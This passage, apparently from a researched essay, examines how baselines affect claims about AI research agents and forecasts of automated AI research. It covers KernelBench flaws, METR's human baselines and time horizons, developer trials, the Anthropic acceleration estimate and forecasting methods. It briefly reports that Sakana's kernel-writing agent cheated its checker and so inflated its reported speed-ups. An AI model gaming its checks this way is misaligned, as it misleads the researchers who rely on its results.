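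Some of the flaws were in the tasks rather than the checker. The evaluation organisation METR had identified about 40 problematic KernelBench tasks, some of which had inefficient reference code. A kernel could beat that code just by leaving out unnecessary steps, much as a neural network can beat a badly chosen fluid solver.

Even with sound reference code, the speed-up depends on how the computer runs it. PyTorch can carry out a program one operation at a time, or it can first compile the program into a form that is often faster. The original paper gives median speed-ups over both:

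| Type of task | Compared with plain PyTorch | Compared with compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| Short sequences of operations | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| Complete networks | 1.29 | 0.92 |

On complete networks, the agent typically beat plain PyTorch but lost to compiled PyTorch. On single operations, compiled PyTorch was the weaker baseline. A programmer would use whichever version was faster for each task. Against that baseline, the three median speedups would be at most 1.13, 1.45 and 0.92. These figures date from before Sakana discovered the cheating.

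Sakana's follow-up checks each kernel with more varied inputs. Its agent still made individual operations run up to 2.5 times as fast as in plain PyTorch, so it did some useful work.

Other researchers now have to screen Sakana's original kernels before using them as a baseline. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with Sakana's fastest kernel for each of 59 problems. If that kernel relied on a cheat or merely called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and tried the next fastest. The comparison was still uneven, because the researchers used Sakana's reported speed-ups over an older version of PyTorch but measured their own against a newer one.

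### Comparing agents with people

A claim that an agent can do a researcher's job needs a human baseline. METR gives people and agents the same tasks and tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* describes METR's human testers as mostly experienced professionals, averaging about five years' experience. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, the testers could also use language models. That makes them a stronger baseline than people working without such models, but a tie with them doesn't show how the agent compares with an unaided person.

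The ranking can also depend on how much time each side gets. An agent can write and test a program within minutes, so it may lead early on. A person may need hours to understand the problem and then keep improving after the agent has run out of ideas. Here is an invented example:

| Time allowed | Agent's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 55 | 70 |

If a developer reported only the two-hour scores, they would be accurate but provide little evidence of how an agent would perform on a week-long project. Other budgets, such as the number of experiments, also affect comparisons. In ARIA's materials task, among the agents that could write programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. The better choice for a laboratory depends on how much each experiment costs.

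In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Skilled professionals are a much stronger baseline than old software or a do-nothing program, so this is good evidence that agents are now competitive at this kind of work.

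The results are weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

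### Weak human baselines

People vary a lot, so a small sample can mislead. Suppose that one expert's time on a task typically differs from the true average by a factor of 2.3. If the differences are random, the typical error shrinks as the number of experts, *n*, grows:

*typical error factor = 2.3^(1 ÷ √n)*

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The error from differences in speed between the experts who time the tasks is a factor of about 1.5 with four experts and about 1.2 with sixteen. Adding experts doesn't help if the whole group is unusually fast or slow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a group error as large as the usual spread between people would change METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

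Ignoring people's failures can make agents look worse than they are. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. If three experts finish a task in four hours and seven give up after eight, the task counts as four hours long, although most of the experts could not do it in twice that time. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts would raise agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Unpaid volunteers could make this worse if they give up sooner than professionals would.

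The longest tasks may have no measured human completion times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that researchers more often have to guess how long these tasks take people. WeirdML, a separate set of machine-learning tasks, uses a language model's estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would take. These estimates are easy to produce, but they can't show that an agent has beaten a person.

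METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained to make the comparison between humans and AI fair. The tests therefore leave out the advantage that a researcher who has worked on the same code for years would have in real life.

People and agents usually work together, and METR has begun to test that as well. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6:

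*speed-up = 8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8*

Random assignment makes it less likely that the better programmers all got the newer model. But the baseline is people using an older AI model, so the figure doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also counts only active human time, not the hours when the model ran by itself.

### A protocol for testing research agents

The checks below cover the main faults, and most of them are useful for any AI method.

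| Step | Fault it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a fixed list of tasks, measures and budgets before testing, and keep the answers hidden | Choosing easy tasks or flattering measures | Writing new tasks, and replacing them once the answers are public |
| Run a null model, such as a program that does nothing or an agent without the relevant data | A broken checker, or a test that doesn't need the claimed ability | A few hours' work |
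| Run the best existing method, and spend as much effort on tuning it as on tuning the agent | An outdated or badly tuned rival | A specialist's time |
| Give the same language model the same budget and instructions in a simple sampling loop | Crediting the agent's design with what the model can do alone | About as much computing as the agent used |
| Search databases and literature for each claimed discovery | Rediscovery of known results | Expert reading, which can take longer than checking the result |
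| Report every attempt and all human input, and release logs and code | Selecting results afterwards, and hidden expert help | Record-keeping, auditors' time and some loss of secrecy |

Developers should test the null model first, because if it passes, the other results mean little. They should ask a specialist to choose and tune the existing method, then publish the hours spent on that method and on the agent. They should give the agent and the simple sampling loop the same brief instructions, without hints written for either.

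Developers can make the record of attempts hard to edit. Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry in which an agent must enter each hypothesis before running a simulation or experiment. Registration is extra paperwork for a person, but an agent can do it automatically. Readers could use the registry to see how many hypotheses failed for each one that succeeded.

If the claim is about replacing or outperforming researchers, the protocol also needs people, and they are likely to cost the most. Suppose that a team tests an agent three times on each of 20 tasks, at $100 a run, and pays experts $100 an hour:

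*agent = 20 × 3 × $100 = $6,000*

*simple sampling with the same budget = $6,000*

*specialist to tune the existing method for two weeks = 80 × $100 = $8,000*

*five experts, eight hours per task = 5 × 8 × 20 × $100 = $80,000*

A team that can't afford to give experts every task could give them a random quarter of the tasks, for $20,000. It should select those tasks before anyone sees the agent's scores.

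## Forecasts of automated research

People who forecast when AI will automate research need to know how much it speeds up a whole research project. Tests on single tasks don't measure this, even with a strong human baseline. Forecasters estimate the speed-up from claims about particular tasks, from surveys and from the recent pace of progress, and a weak baseline in any of these makes the forecast wrong too.

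### From a faster task to faster research

Most projects combine work that AI speeds up with work that it doesn't, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If *f* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is the speed-up on that share, then:

*total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

Suppose a developer claims that AI makes some kind of work 100 times faster, but a fair comparison would show it is only twice as fast.

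| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if s = 100 | Total speed-up if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.3 |

If the share is 90%, a forecaster who believed the claim would expect ten years of research to take about 13 months, while the corrected forecast is five and a half years. If the share is 50%, the correction changes the forecast less, from about five years to seven and a half.

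A project's total speed-up depends on how much of the work AI accelerates and by how much. Even if AI instantly did the work that used to take half the project's time, the project would finish only twice as fast. Kwa similarly argues that faster coding can raise software output only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck.

The formula applies to a fixed list of tasks that people do one after another. But people who can code faster may try ideas they would otherwise have dropped, and newer models may help with a larger share of the work. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the current values of *f* and *s* and how they will change.

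The baseline for both the task and the project is the same research done without AI. People don't normally do the same project twice, so researchers have to approximate this baseline. The most direct way is to choose at random which tasks people do without AI.

### Two trials with software developers

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to speed up the work.

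A second trial began in August 2025, with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less:

*speed-up for returning developers = 1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22*

*speed-up for new developers = 1 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.04*

Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

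An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI:

*speed-up on all ten tasks = (18 + 20) ÷ (17.1 + 2) ≈ 2.0*

*speed-up without the tenth task = 18 ÷ 17.1 ≈ 1.05*

However, the larger figure may exaggerate the benefit. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task, AI made an extra task possible rather than saving 18 hours.

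METR had other difficulties. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR's first trial is good evidence that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down on projects they knew, but its second is weak evidence about later tools. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and random assignment of people instead of tasks. Assigning people would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR's later pilot study with two Claude models avoided this problem by letting everyone use AI, so it had no baseline without AI.

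### Surveys and the withdrawn MIT paper

Surveys are cheaper, but respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. In a May 2026 report on its own survey, METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful" and says people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) was more critical of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, concluding that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

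The choice between a survey and a trial can move a forecast by years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) explained how they prefer to predict when AI will fully automate coding. They take the current speed-up in coding, subtract 1, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and continue the trend until it reaches the level they associate with full automation. According to the AI Futures Project, their forecasting group, Kokotajlo chose a current speed-up of 2 after treating METR's figure of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and considering an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4.

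For a speed-up of 2, the quantity that doubles is 1. For METR's 1.04 it is 0.04, and for the staff survey's 4 it is 3. If it doubles every six months, a rate chosen only for illustration, then:

*delay from using 1.04 instead of 2 = log₂(1 ÷ 0.04) × 6 ≈ 28 months*

*time gained from using 4 instead of 2 = log₂(3 ÷ 1) × 6 ≈ 10 months*

The forecast could therefore shift by more than three years depending on which evidence the forecaster trusted. The two sources also cover different people at different times, so neither is simply a correction of the other.

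A well-known paper by an MIT graduate student once seemed to provide better evidence from science itself. It reported that an AI tool had made materials scientists at a company more productive, and one admirer called it the best paper yet on AI's effect on scientific discovery. McGreivy cited it in early drafts of his article, then removed it when MIT sought its withdrawal over concerns about the integrity of the research, not a weak baseline. Forecasts need comparisons of scientists with and without an AI tool, but this paper's figures are not reliable enough to use.

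### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The most influential recent estimate compares Anthropic's progress with its own earlier pace. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By that measure, progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

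Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of the increase gives about the same figure:

*1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7*

The 1.7-fold speed-up is in overall progress, which depends on computing power as well as people's work. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. For example, if AI sped up only half of what drives progress, it would have to make that half almost six times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

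The baseline is Anthropic's earlier pace, which may differ from the pace it would have now without AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a blogger's thread begun in 2024) offers another explanation for the change. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's earlier jump, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

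This objection can't be dismissed, because METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a better training method could have the same effect without more compute. The estimate also depends on the analysis. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's models and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

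The estimate could also understate the speed-up over research done entirely without AI, because Anthropic's staff were already using some AI during the baseline period.

Outsiders can't determine from the published evidence how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public figures support the claim that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but they give much weaker support to the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

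Even so, the estimate surprised people who had followed the question closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had been less than 4%.

### Time horizons

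METR's best-known trend compares AI with people. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on difficult tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, they will reach a working month of 167 hours in:

*log₂(167 ÷ 27) × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months*

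Errors in the human baseline have less effect on this trend than one might expect. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons move up or down together and the doubling time stays the same. Even an error of 2.3 times, the size of the usual spread between people, would move the date for any given horizon by only about four months:

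*log₂(2.3) × 3.6 ≈ 4.3 months*

An error that grows with task length could change the estimated doubling time. For example, the people METR used on the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The larger difficulty is deciding what a time horizon means for research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. Horizons also depend heavily on the type of task. For programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades at 50% reliability by the end of 2026. At 90% reliability, it predicted hours or days.

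A rising time horizon therefore shows that models can complete longer tasks of a certain kind. Estimating the research speed-up also requires knowing how much of a researcher's work consists of such tasks, which is *f* in the formula.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Before a language model learns to answer questions or use tools, it learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that companies could use it to compare progress and agree on safety standards.

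*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

As with the Anthropic estimate, the baseline is the company's own past. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the change. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

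Suppose research produces improvements worth 0.05 a year, but training problems keep them out of every model for two years. In the third year, all three years' improvements arrive together. The record would show no progress for two years and then a fall of 0.15, although the research had gone at the same speed throughout. People should rule out this kind of delay before they conclude that AI caused the acceleration. The improvement would still be real, but how long the faster pace will last would remain an open question.

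Loss also measures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss figures break from their earlier trend, but two broader capability indexes do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A sevenfold acceleration in loss is therefore not equivalent to the same acceleration in ability, let alone in research.

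### What forecasters expect

In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, every contributor forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

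Their methods give somewhat different dates:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, assuming a current speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

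The methods share some of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The top two rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the third uses Anthropic's own data. If the 1.7 figure is too high, the first date in the table is too early. When the team also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, its model gave a later date, because the speed-up would then have been growing more slowly than in the model's usual settings.

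Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that the evidence points strongly to earlier automation but is less confident about what would happen next. Progress at Anthropic sped up although growth in training compute did not, which counts against the view that extra research effort barely helps without faster growth in compute. This isn't evidence for or against the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would keep progress from accelerating beyond several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the evidence on whether AI would keep accelerating its own progress "could still go either way".

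Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. A plausible reason for the chasm is that reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to something like choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America).

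The gap matters for forecasts because the index behind the 1.7 also consists mostly of well-defined tasks. If choosing directions and judging results take up much of a researcher's time, then *f* is smaller than those scores suggest. But METR's tests show models improving at such work, so the gap may limit forecasts for next year more than those for the next decade.

McGreivy (2025) expects "incremental, uneven scientific progress" from AI unless major breakthroughs occur, which he considers unlikely. He also warns against treating adoption as evidence of usefulness. The share of scientific publications using AI rose from 2% in 2015 to almost 8% in 2022. But scientists who use AI receive about three times as many citations on average, so they have a reason to adopt it even if it doesn't speed up their research.

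### How past forecasts have done

Recent forecasts by people who expected rapid AI progress have mostly been more accurate. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

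AI 2027, a detailed scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted faster progress for that year than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The group has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Less than a year later, the group moved its forecast for AI researchers earlier, mainly because of METR's higher estimate of the speed-up. The speed-up is the hardest input to measure, and small changes in it shift the forecast date substantially.

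Scientific claims about AI can be exaggerated even while forecasts of its progress are too cautious, because the two mostly concern different kinds of AI. Many of the claims that shrank when compared with stronger baselines were about special-purpose models, such as networks that simulate fluids or predict the effects of mutations. McGreivy says his criticism concerns these models, not language models. The forecasts that proved too low were mainly about general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which have since solved famous mathematical problems. A drop in a fluid simulator's advantage from a thousandfold to sevenfold is not evidence that these agents will improve slowly.

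Sakana AI's inflated kernel speed-ups are an exception to this division, since they came from an agent built on language models. Forecasters also can't infer a research speed-up directly from the results Todd scored. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, and revenue reflects what customers will pay for, but neither is a comparison between research with AI and the same research without it.

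The speed-up will also differ between fields. An AI system can test a new program or check a formal proof on a computer, often within minutes, but a chemist still has to heat a powder and measure the product. If making and testing samples takes 70% of the time in a materials project and AI does everything else instantly, the total speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 times. A larger speed-up would require faster experiments or fewer of them.
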